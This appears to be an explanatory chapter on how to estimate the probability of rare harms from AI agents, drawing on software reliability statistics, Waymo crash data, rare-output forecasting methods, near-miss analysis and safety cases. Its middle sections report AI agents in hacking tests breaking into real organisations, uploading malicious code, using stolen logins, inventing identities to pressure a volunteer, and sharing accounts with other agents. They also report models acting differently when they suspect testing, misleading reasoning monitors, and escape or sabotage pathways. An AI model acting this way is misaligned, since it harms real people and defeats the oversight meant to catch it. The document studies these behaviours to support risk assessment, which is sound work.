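Two papers from 1993 argue that no statistical method avoids this problem for software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software whose maximum allowed probability of failure during a flight of one to ten hours is between one in 10 million and one in a billion. It examines and rejects two possible shortcuts.

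The first shortcut is to predict the eventual failure rate from a statistical model of how the time between failures grows as programmers find and fix faults. But the later faults take longest to find. If the first failure came after 100 hours and each fix doubled the time to the next failure, the programmers would need about a billion hours of testing to reach an interval of a billion hours.

A second approach is to have separate teams write two versions of a program, so that one can take over when the other fails. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. If 1% of one version's failures also affect the other, perhaps because both teams misread the same specification, both fail once in 10 million hours. Testing each version separately can't rule this out. Showing that joint failures are rarer than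 one in a billion hours again takes 3 billion hours of testing, with both versions running together.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record implies about the future. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, a system that has run for *t* hours without failing will run for another *s* hours with probability:

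*t* ÷ (*t* + *s*)

After 10,000 clean hours, the chance of another 10,000 is only 50%, and the chance of another million is about 1%.

Neither paper claims that such software must be unsafe. A program might fail less than once in a billion hours, but nobody could demonstrate this by testing it before it went into service. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the reliability levels that anyone can scientifically justify "relatively modest".

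### Adding what assessors already know

Assessors usually have other evidence, such as an inspection of the bank's payment limit and the agent's permissions. Bayesian statistics lets them combine this evidence with the test record. They start with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and update it after each trial. But few assessors could defend a prior this detailed, and a small change in it can greatly change the result when failures are rare.

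Littlewood, Strigini and other researchers later developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. Assessors state only the part of the prior they can defend. The method then finds the least favourable prior distribution consistent with that part and uses it to calculate their confidence.

For the purchasing agent, the assessors might be 90% confident after their inspection that the yearly chance of the $1 billion loss is at most 1 in 10,000. They want 95% confidence that it is at most 1 in 1,000. The least favourable distribution puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where an agent that breaks the limit has the best chance of passing the test. After *n* loss-free system-years:

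confidence = (0.9 × 0.9999^*n*) ÷ (0.9 × 0.9999^*n* + 0.1 × 0.999^*n*)

This reaches 95% when *n* is about 830, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. The reduction depends on how confident the assessors were at the start.

| Initial confidence that the chance is at most 1 in 10,000 | Loss-free system-years needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

In the last row, the inspection has replaced testing, so the claim depends entirely on the assessors' judgement. Confident experts can be very wrong, as General Electric probably was about the odds of a failed reactor shutdown, and an assessor with a reason to approve the agent could make the same mistake.

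The inspection also has to support a stricter limit than the one under test. If the assessors were 90% confident only that the chance was at most 1 in 1,000, no number of clean years would raise their confidence in that limit. The least favourable distribution would put the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, too close to the limit for testing to show the difference.

The method helps less with extreme targets. A tester who starts out 90% confident that the rate is one in 10 billion hours would still need about 830 million hours of testing to show that it is below one in a billion.

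### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have the best operating records of any AI system that can kill people. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. US drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse would take 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million). A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would need more than 12 years to drive that far.

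Proving a modest improvement takes much longer, because the assessors have to count enough deaths to distinguish the car's death rate from that of human drivers. If the car's true rate were 20% lower, it would have to drive about 5 billion miles to have even a 50% chance of showing that it was safer, and it would cause about 43 deaths over that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

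By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. The newest peer-reviewed results, in *Do time of day and day of week matter* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, cover the first 127 million miles, up to September 2025. They compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in four counties in Arizona, California and Texas. They weighted the human figures to match where and when Waymo's cars drove, because Waymo does more of its driving late at night and in dense areas than human drivers do, and people crash more often in those conditions.

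| Crashes involving | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 77% to 88% |
| An airbag deployment | 86% | 80% to 93% |
| A serious or fatal injury | 90% | 78% to 100% |

The researchers work for Waymo, but an independent study has similar results. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute funded by US car insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles. It estimates that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The institute's researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and counted only 22% of the 736 crashes in their data. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

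Waymo's injury figures also depend on an estimate of how many crashes people fail to report. On its public safety page, the company assumes that police records miss 32% of human injury crashes and raises the human crash rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes over 271.3 million miles would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, a reprint of a Waymo post, acknowledges that fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison. Waymo's main figures combine fatal crashes with those that cause serious injuries. They imply about three such crashes in 271.3 million miles, compared with 58 for human drivers, so probably between zero and three of them were fatal.

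| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

Even the lowest of these bounds is slightly above the 1.09 deaths that RAND used. The comparison is rough because the bounds are for crashes and RAND's figure is for deaths. The US average may also be the wrong benchmark for a few cities, because on ordinary streets, according to Awan, drivers in Memphis are in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston. Waymo's cars may well kill fewer people than human drivers do, since they cause far fewer serious injuries, but this is an inference from injuries to deaths.

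The results also don't show that Waymo meets Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver, because nobody has reliable records of how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

### What is a mile for an AI agent?

Most self-driving companies publish their crashes but not their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around this by comparing the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have, but this can't show which crash more often. For AI agents, it isn't clear what the equivalent of a mile would be, as two sets of incidents from 2026 illustrate.

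On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of a model's work) from tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It later found that this search had left out a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

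In the incident that most worried Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 was told in its test instructions that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. The model uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience that July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and the other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for an open-source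 project, but the volunteer refused.

| Search | Cases | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, wide search | 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
| Anthropic, first search | 3 incidents | 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 47,000 |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 runs | 43 runs | 1 in 5 |

The last rate is about 25 million times the first, although Mythos 5 appears in both. Most of the difference comes from what the denominators count. Anthropic's 481 million transcripts include training exercises and tests that had nothing to do with hacking, and most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. The 141,000 come from hacking tests with possible internet access, so opportunities were more common. In AISI's 43 runs, the model always had internet access and a difficult hacking task. Some prompts also contained an error that made the task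 look impossible to complete within the rules.

Anthropic also counted incidents in which Claude gained access to a real system, while AISI counted runs with any action outside the permitted scope, including failed attempts. Anthropic's four incidents consist of seven runs, because four runs attacked the same target. Counting runs instead of incidents would change its wide rate to 1 in 69 million. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a rate per hour would be different again.

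None of these figures measures how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Both organisations had switched off safeguards that customers' models have. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, and AISI doesn't yet know how likely it is outside tests.

For the purchasing agent, the most informative denominator is probably the number of opportunities to do harm. If the agent places a million orders without breaking any rules, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 violations per million orders. But perhaps only 200 of those orders gave it a reason to break a rule, such as a supplier's website refusing its login. The bound per opportunity is then 3 in 200, or 1.5%. If suppliers tightened their security and the next million orders included 10,000 such opportunities, the agent could break the rules up to 150 times without exceeding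 this second bound, compared with 3 times under the first.

Counting opportunities takes more work because someone has to define an opportunity and find every one. A vendor would also prefer the larger denominator because it gives a lower rate.

### When a clean record misleads

The rule of three assumes that past trials are a fair sample of future ones. In a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini agrees with the RAND conclusion but points out that it assumes neither the car nor the way people use it will change. These and other assumptions can fail for AI agents in several ways.

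**Updated models.** A new model may fail at a very different rate. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A later update could raise the rate instead. If the purchasing agent's vendor replaced the model every six months and restarted the count each time, it would need 6,000 agents running at once to collect 3,000 system-years before each replacement. To reuse the old record, the vendor would need separate evidence that the new model was at least as safe.

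**Changing tasks.** Waymo's cities have little snow, so its record is almost no evidence of how safely it drives in snow. Similarly, a purchasing agent with a clean record in office supplies may not be safe buying medicines. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged its behaviour in tests roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. But the company had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, and its tests did not predict what happened in one.

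Trials that influence one another or share a cause of failure provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The nine runs are therefore not nine separate pieces of evidence. Treating the 43 runs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 10% to 36% for Mythos 5, but the true uncertainty is larger. Copies of the purchasing agent also share a model and may face the same frauds. If 300 copies always failed together or not at all, ten years without a failure would amount to ten trials instead of 3,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 26% a year instead of 0.1%.

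**Adversarial users.** As with safety integrity levels, a failure rate measured with random tests is a poor guide when fraudsters choose the inputs. If the agent rejects 30,000 randomly generated forgeries, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a fraudster who used software to try 50,000 variations would have a better than 99% chance of finding one that works.

**Undetected harm.** If auditors notice only half of all losses, the purchasing agent needs 6,000 apparently loss-free system-years instead of 3,000. Anthropic's wide search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works. But a search with a 47% chance of detecting each incident would still have a 5% chance of finding all four, so there could be as many unknown incidents as known ones. The known incidents may also be the easiest to find. The monitors Anthropic tested, which read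 a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the situation as a simulation.

AISI noticed its own incident only because its security staff saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It has since scanned about 40,000 earlier transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

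A model may behave better when it suspects that it is being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Claude Mythos Preview considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. If the model behaved well in those cases only because of its suspicion, 1,000 tests without a failure would count as only 710, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.3% to 0.42%. If it instead recognised exactly those tests that offered a chance to do serious harm, none of the useful tests would count, and running more of the same kind would not help.

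Tests can also overestimate harm. In Anthropic's simulation, the two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better in the real world, so the 30% could be too high. But Mythos 5 had also described its surroundings as simulated while it was attacking real systems. When Anthropic replayed parts of that incident with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

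A company can avoid some of this uncertainty by mixing tests into real work. It could place forged invoices among the real ones in the purchasing agent's inbox and arrange for the bank to cancel any payment on a forgery before the money left. If the forgeries were realistic and varied enough, 3,000 rejections in a row would support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for forgeries of that kind. The company could not safely test for the $1 billion loss this way, because the agent would need real access to that much money.

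## Can rare harms be forecast from more common behaviour?

A test of a few thousand questions will almost never produce a once-in-a-billion failure, but it can show how close a model comes to failing. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse the same question thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five, answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers asked each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

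Each question has its own probability of getting a harmful answer. Forecasters measure these probabilities on a small set of questions, then estimate the highest probability in a much larger set.

### Extending the line

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast rare harms from more common behaviour in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, using extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods. Averages of many random quantities tend towards a bell curve. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes a similar result for extremes, which is that the tails of very different distributions have similar shapes under weak conditions.

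Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, convert each question's probability *p* of a harmful answer into a score that rises with *p*:

score = −ln(−ln *p*)

If the tail has a shape called the Gumbel distribution, the score that only one question in *n* exceeds follows a straight line:

score(*n*) = *c* + *d* × ln *n*

They fit *c* and *d* to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to the number of questions expected in real use, and convert the result back into a probability.

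Suppose testers show the purchasing agent 1,000 forged invoices, many times each. One forgery in 100 has at least a 1-in-10,000 chance of fooling the agent, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1-in-1,000 chance. A line through these two points has *c* ≈ −2.80 and *d* ≈ 0.125.

| Number of forgeries | Chance that the most convincing one fools the agent |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
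| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 5.4% |
| 1 billion | 29% |

The forecast is sensitive to the few points it uses. The forecast for 100,000 forgeries would fall to 0.6% if the most convincing forgery in the test had a chance of 1 in 2,000, and rise to 5.9% if that chance were 1 in 500. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Only 34% of the forecasts were underestimates,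 the dangerous kind of error, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The longest extrapolation was to a set about 1,000 times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold for billions of questions, but checking this would cost too much. The last row of the table extends the line a millionfold, far beyond the range tested.

A harm limit usually depends more on the total risk across all questions than on the risk from the single worst one. Small risks accumulate over many questions, as they do over an agent's steps in a long task. If each of a million questions has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

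Measuring each *p* by asking the same question thousands of times takes a lot of computation. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence directly from the model's word probabilities. This leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

### Making the failure common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling can estimate a small probability with fewer samples than random sampling needs. Testers choose inputs or outputs that make failure common, then give each failure less weight to correct for that choice.

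Suppose one invoice in a million carries a forged bank stamp, and the agent pays 20% of those. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million invoices to find one such payment. A tester instead prepares 1,000 invoices, half of them with the stamp, and the agent pays 100. The stamp is 500,000 times more common in the test than in reality, so each payment counts as 1/500,000 of a failure:

(100 ÷ 500,000) ÷ 1,000 = 1 in 5 million

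The estimate depends on how well the tester knows which kinds of invoice cause failures. If one invoice in 100,000 imitates a tax demand, and the agent also pays a tenth of those, the true failure rate is six times the estimate. The tester's 500 ordinary invoices would almost certainly include no such imitation, so the estimate would stay at 1 in 5 million.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared importance sampling with a method that doesn't need to find any failures. Wu and Hilton used very small language models, with one, two or four layers, and random inputs such as strings of Spanish word fragments. Each method had to estimate how often a model would choose a particular next token (a word or part of one) and could run the model only 65,536 times. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model about 4.3 billion times.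 They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

The alternative, activation extrapolation, uses the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a token. Wu and Hilton recorded these numbers for many inputs, split each set into two uncorrelated parts, and recombined parts from different inputs. This can turn 65,536 recordings into more than 4 billion artificial ones. The estimated probability of the rare token is the share of these artificial recordings that would produce it.

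Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still saw promise in activation extrapolation, because some failures are practically impossible to find. They give the example of a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

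The ranking also depended on a correction that would not be available in practice. Many estimates were zero, which the scoring rule couldn't handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results using the known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a scoring rule that accepts zeros. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate probabilities. Their own method was less biased, but the older form of activation extrapolation did better when the scoring rule penalised underestimates heavily. An auditor checking a limit on severe harm has good reason to use such a rule, since an estimate of zero could lead them to approve a dangerous system.

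### Larger models and real harmful answers

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) have since extended importance sampling to larger models in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They change a model's weights until a rare output becomes common, then correct the estimate for the change. They tested the method on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, for outputs as rare as one in a billion. For one group of outputs rarer than one in 10 million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling.

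The estimates are still rough. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the truth. If an output's true probability is 1 in 100 million, its estimate could therefore be anywhere from about 1 in 6 million to 1 in 1.6 billion.

Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of harmful answers instead of particular tokens. They made each model less safe by adding a "steering" vector to its internal activity, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They then used these estimates in an extreme-value forecast, which avoided the single-sentence shortcut that Jones and colleagues took. But the forecast was an easier test, because they used 30% of their questions to predict the worst case in the other 70%, a set only 2.3 times larger. They split the questions at random, so rewordings of the same question would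 usually have appeared in both sets.

These methods need access to a model's weights, which outside auditors often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. The researchers find the prompts that produce the most extreme behaviour, vary them, keep the variations with the most extreme results, and repeat. If they keep the top tenth each round, behaviour that appears after four rounds has a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

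The method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 tests, but the behaviour tested was excessively long answers, which are easy to grade from mild to severe. The prompts were also artificial, and Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

A more ambitious approach would calculate the probability from the model's weights without running it. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did this for simple neural networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,700 samples. The method does not yet work well on trained networks, whose weights are far from random.

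None of these studies estimates a one-in-a-billion failure by an agent that uses tools over a long task.

### Forecasts checked against real use

OpenAI has compared forecasts of more common misbehaviour with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release.

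Most forecasts for three releases were within a factor of two to five of the measured rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the measured rate was 35.2, a factor of 21 higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. For GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would not change from the previous model, although it was more accurate for behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

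Another advantage of using real conversations is that a model is less likely to classify them as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

Simulation can't replace extrapolation for the rarest harms. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of it appearing is about 10%.

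### Learning from near misses

Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of rare accidents from a different kind of common event, the precursor, in which some of the steps towards an accident occur but the rest don't. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators cut back the emergency cooling. The core was unharmed because the reactor was at low power and someone stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later, the same combination of faults caused the Three Mile Island accident.

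The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed accident precursors systematically since 1979. For each event, analysts take the failures that occurred as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. They then add up these chances and divide by the years of operation to estimate the accident rate.

Suppose forgeries fooled purchasing agents 50 times in 1,000 system-years. The payment ceiling stopped 45 of the payments, and human approvers caught the other five. If approvers miss 20% of forgeries, those five near misses correspond to one expected loss per 1,000 system-years (5 × 0.2). This estimate is much tighter than one based only on the absence of losses, which under the rule of three would put the rate below about 3 in 1,000.

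The analyst could also start from all 50 forgeries. If the ceiling fails 10% of the time and the approver fails 20% of the time, the expected number of losses is again one (50 × 0.1 × 0.2). Adding the two results would count the same danger twice.

The estimate also depends on how often the approver fails once the ceiling has failed. If a fraudster disabled the ceiling by tampering with records the approver relies on, the approver might miss 60% of forgeries instead of 20%, which would triple the accident rate.

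Published AI incidents are a poor substitute for these records. US nuclear plants must report specified types of event, even those that cause no harm, and regulators know how many years each reactor has run. AI companies choose most of what they publish about near misses and rarely publish how often their agents had an opportunity to cause harm.

Selective reporting can distort an estimate in either direction. Suppose agents cause 1,000 mild incidents for every severe one, and companies publish 1% of the mild incidents but all the severe ones. The public record would show ten mild incidents for each severe one. Someone relying on that record would estimate that 1 in 11 incidents is severe, about 90 times the true share. If companies instead hid severe incidents to avoid lawsuits, the estimate would be too low.

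Anthropic's search for break-ins is closer to what precursor analysis needs, because it covered a known number of transcripts. But an analyst would still have to estimate how often the safeguards missing from those tests would have failed. Published incidents are more useful for finding accident sequences that nobody had considered, because a single honest report can reveal one.

### When extrapolation fails

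Mild failures can help forecast severe ones only if both have the same cause. On the day in 2010 when the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, killing 11 workers, managers were visiting partly to celebrate seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. Falls and cut hands have different causes from a blowout, so a low rate of minor injuries was little evidence about the risk of one. Similarly, thousands of misread decimal points in an AI purchasing agent's orders would be little evidence of how likely it was to pay $1 billion to a fraudster.

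The tested inputs must also resemble those in real use. Jones and colleagues assumed this and didn't test what happens when the two differ. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. When another model rephrased one question about making someone feel inferior, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from 1 in 200 billion to about 1 in 670. Fraudsters could exploit this by rewording their forgeries.

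Extrapolation also fails if behaviour changes abruptly at some threshold. Suppose the agent always pays when an invoice contains a certain phrase, which appears in one forgery in a million. A test of 1,000 forgeries has a 99.9% chance of missing the phrase. The fitted line would still give the most convincing of a million forgeries a 5.4% chance of success, although there is a 63% chance that at least one of them contains the phrase and would certainly be paid.

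A model that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to do harm would produce the same pattern deliberately. Wu and Hilton suggest testing for this with a range of inputs wide enough to give every possible real situation some probability, however small. This would require estimating those tiny probabilities without first finding the situation that triggers the behaviour.

Checks on the fit can catch some of these problems. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes checks that researchers commit to in advance, including whether the curve fits and whether the result depends on the cut-off for extreme cases. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training a model so that forecasts from a few tasks match its worst performance across many. Neither approach can detect a threshold that no test input has crossed.

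Forecasting harm requires more than an accurate forecast of outputs. If the purchasing agent reads 10 million invoices a year and wrongly tries to pay 1 in 5 million, it will attempt two bad payments a year. If the ceiling and the approver fail independently at the rates above, one of these payments gets through about every 25 years. That payment could cost $5,000 or $1 billion, depending on the bank balance, the fraudster and how soon someone notices, and the output forecast covers none of these factors.

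## Can a risk report or safety case support the number?

When a harm is too rare for tests or forecasts to estimate its likelihood, the company has to argue that the harm is unlikely. The company can break the risk into parts, support each part with the best available evidence, and show how the parts combine. Engineers call this kind of argument a safety case.

A safety case for the purchasing agent might claim that the yearly chance of the $1 billion loss is at most 1 in 1,000. Four smaller claims would support it, setting limits on how often a skilful forgery arrives, how often it fools the agent, and how often the payment ceiling and the human approver fail. The evidence might be email records, a test with planted forgeries, an inspection of the bank's software and a trial of the approver. The company also has to claim that these failures are independent, or it can't multiply the four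 figures.

### From oil platforms to AI models

In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain then required the operator of every offshore installation to submit a safety case, an argument that the installation is safe enough to operate. The operator, who knows the installation best, makes the argument, and the regulator checks it for flaws.

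People who already believe a system is safe can write a poor safety case without noticing. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A recent safety case for the Nimrod had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

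For AI, Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished four kinds of argument in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer can argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy although it could do harm, or that a credible AI adviser vouches for it. An argument from weakness is the easiest to test, but it stops holding as models become more capable. A model can also do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases that cover training.

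Probabilistic risk assessment, the method of the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, can supply the numbers for such an argument. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues describe a version for AI systems. Assessors first list aspects of the system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use. They trace how each aspect could lead to harm, and work backwards from possible harms to their causes. They then assign each pathway a likelihood band and a severity band, record their assumptions, and combine the results in a report card.

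By considering the purchasing agent's ability to write convincing emails, assessors might find a danger that a list of payment errors would miss, such as false refund instructions sent to every supplier. But probability bands leave a wide range when there are many pathways. If ten independent pathways each have a yearly probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the chance of at least one accident that year is between about 1% and 10%.

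### When the argument is wrong

A calculated risk is the risk if the calculation is right. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that for very rare disasters, the chance of a mistake in the argument can matter more than the figure it produces. If *p* is the calculated risk, *q* the chance that the argument is wrong, and *r* the risk if it is wrong:

overall risk = (1 − *q*) × *p* + *q* × *r*

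Suppose the calculated risk is one in a million, the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the risk would then be 1 in 100:

(0.99 × 0.000001) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0001

The overall risk is about 1 in 10,000, roughly 100 times the calculated figure.

| Calculated risk | Chance the argument is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
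| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

Making the calculated risk 1,000 times smaller barely changes the overall risk. The company would do better to check the argument or add a safeguard that works even if the argument is wrong, such as a lower bank balance.

Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954 the US hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons of energy, at least two and a half times what its designers had predicted. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel was inert, an error that more careful arithmetic would not have corrected.

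Because *q* and *r* are guesses, the formula is cruder than the calculation it replaces, and a wrong argument can still have a true conclusion. But reporting only the calculated risk in effect sets *q* to zero, which is also a guess and almost certainly a worse one. Assessors who have no basis for estimating *r* can assume the worst case, analysed by Littlewood and colleagues in 2011, in which disaster is certain if the argument is wrong. An assessor who is 99% confident that the risk is at most one in a million can then claim only that it is below about 1 in 100.

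A second argument can help if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If each of two arguments has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000, and the overall risk in the example falls to about 2 in a million. If both rest on a premise that has a 0.5% chance of being false, the overall risk can't fall below about 1 in 20,000.

### How Anthropic divides the risk

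Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the most detailed public arguments of this kind. It covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons for the models Anthropic had on July 15. The part on misalignment comes closest to a calculation, and it covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2, which is slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

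Anthropic counts a model's internal computation as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would call it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic wrote for its models. The computation must also be able to influence what the model does. Honest mistakes don't count, so the definition would exclude most of the purchasing agent's overpayments.

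The risk is the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that nobody prevents. This has the form of an expected loss, but Anthropic does not state it in deaths, dollars or any other unit. Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe, in which a model might neglect or sabotage safety research, plant flaws in code or training data to help later models, escape or run unsupervised inside the company, or interfere with other AI developers or governments.

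For misalignment that arises naturally and leads to harm through one of these pathways, Anthropic distinguishes three kinds. Known misalignment is the kind it has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model across so many situations that it should show up in training or tests. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear in situations narrow enough for tests to miss. The risk from each kind is a product:

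risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it exists × share of the harm that nobody prevents

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm if it exists | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when combined with the harm | Low when combined with the chance | Likely |

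The argument's last two claims are that the eight pathways cover the risk well enough and that the risk from misalignment someone creates deliberately is low.

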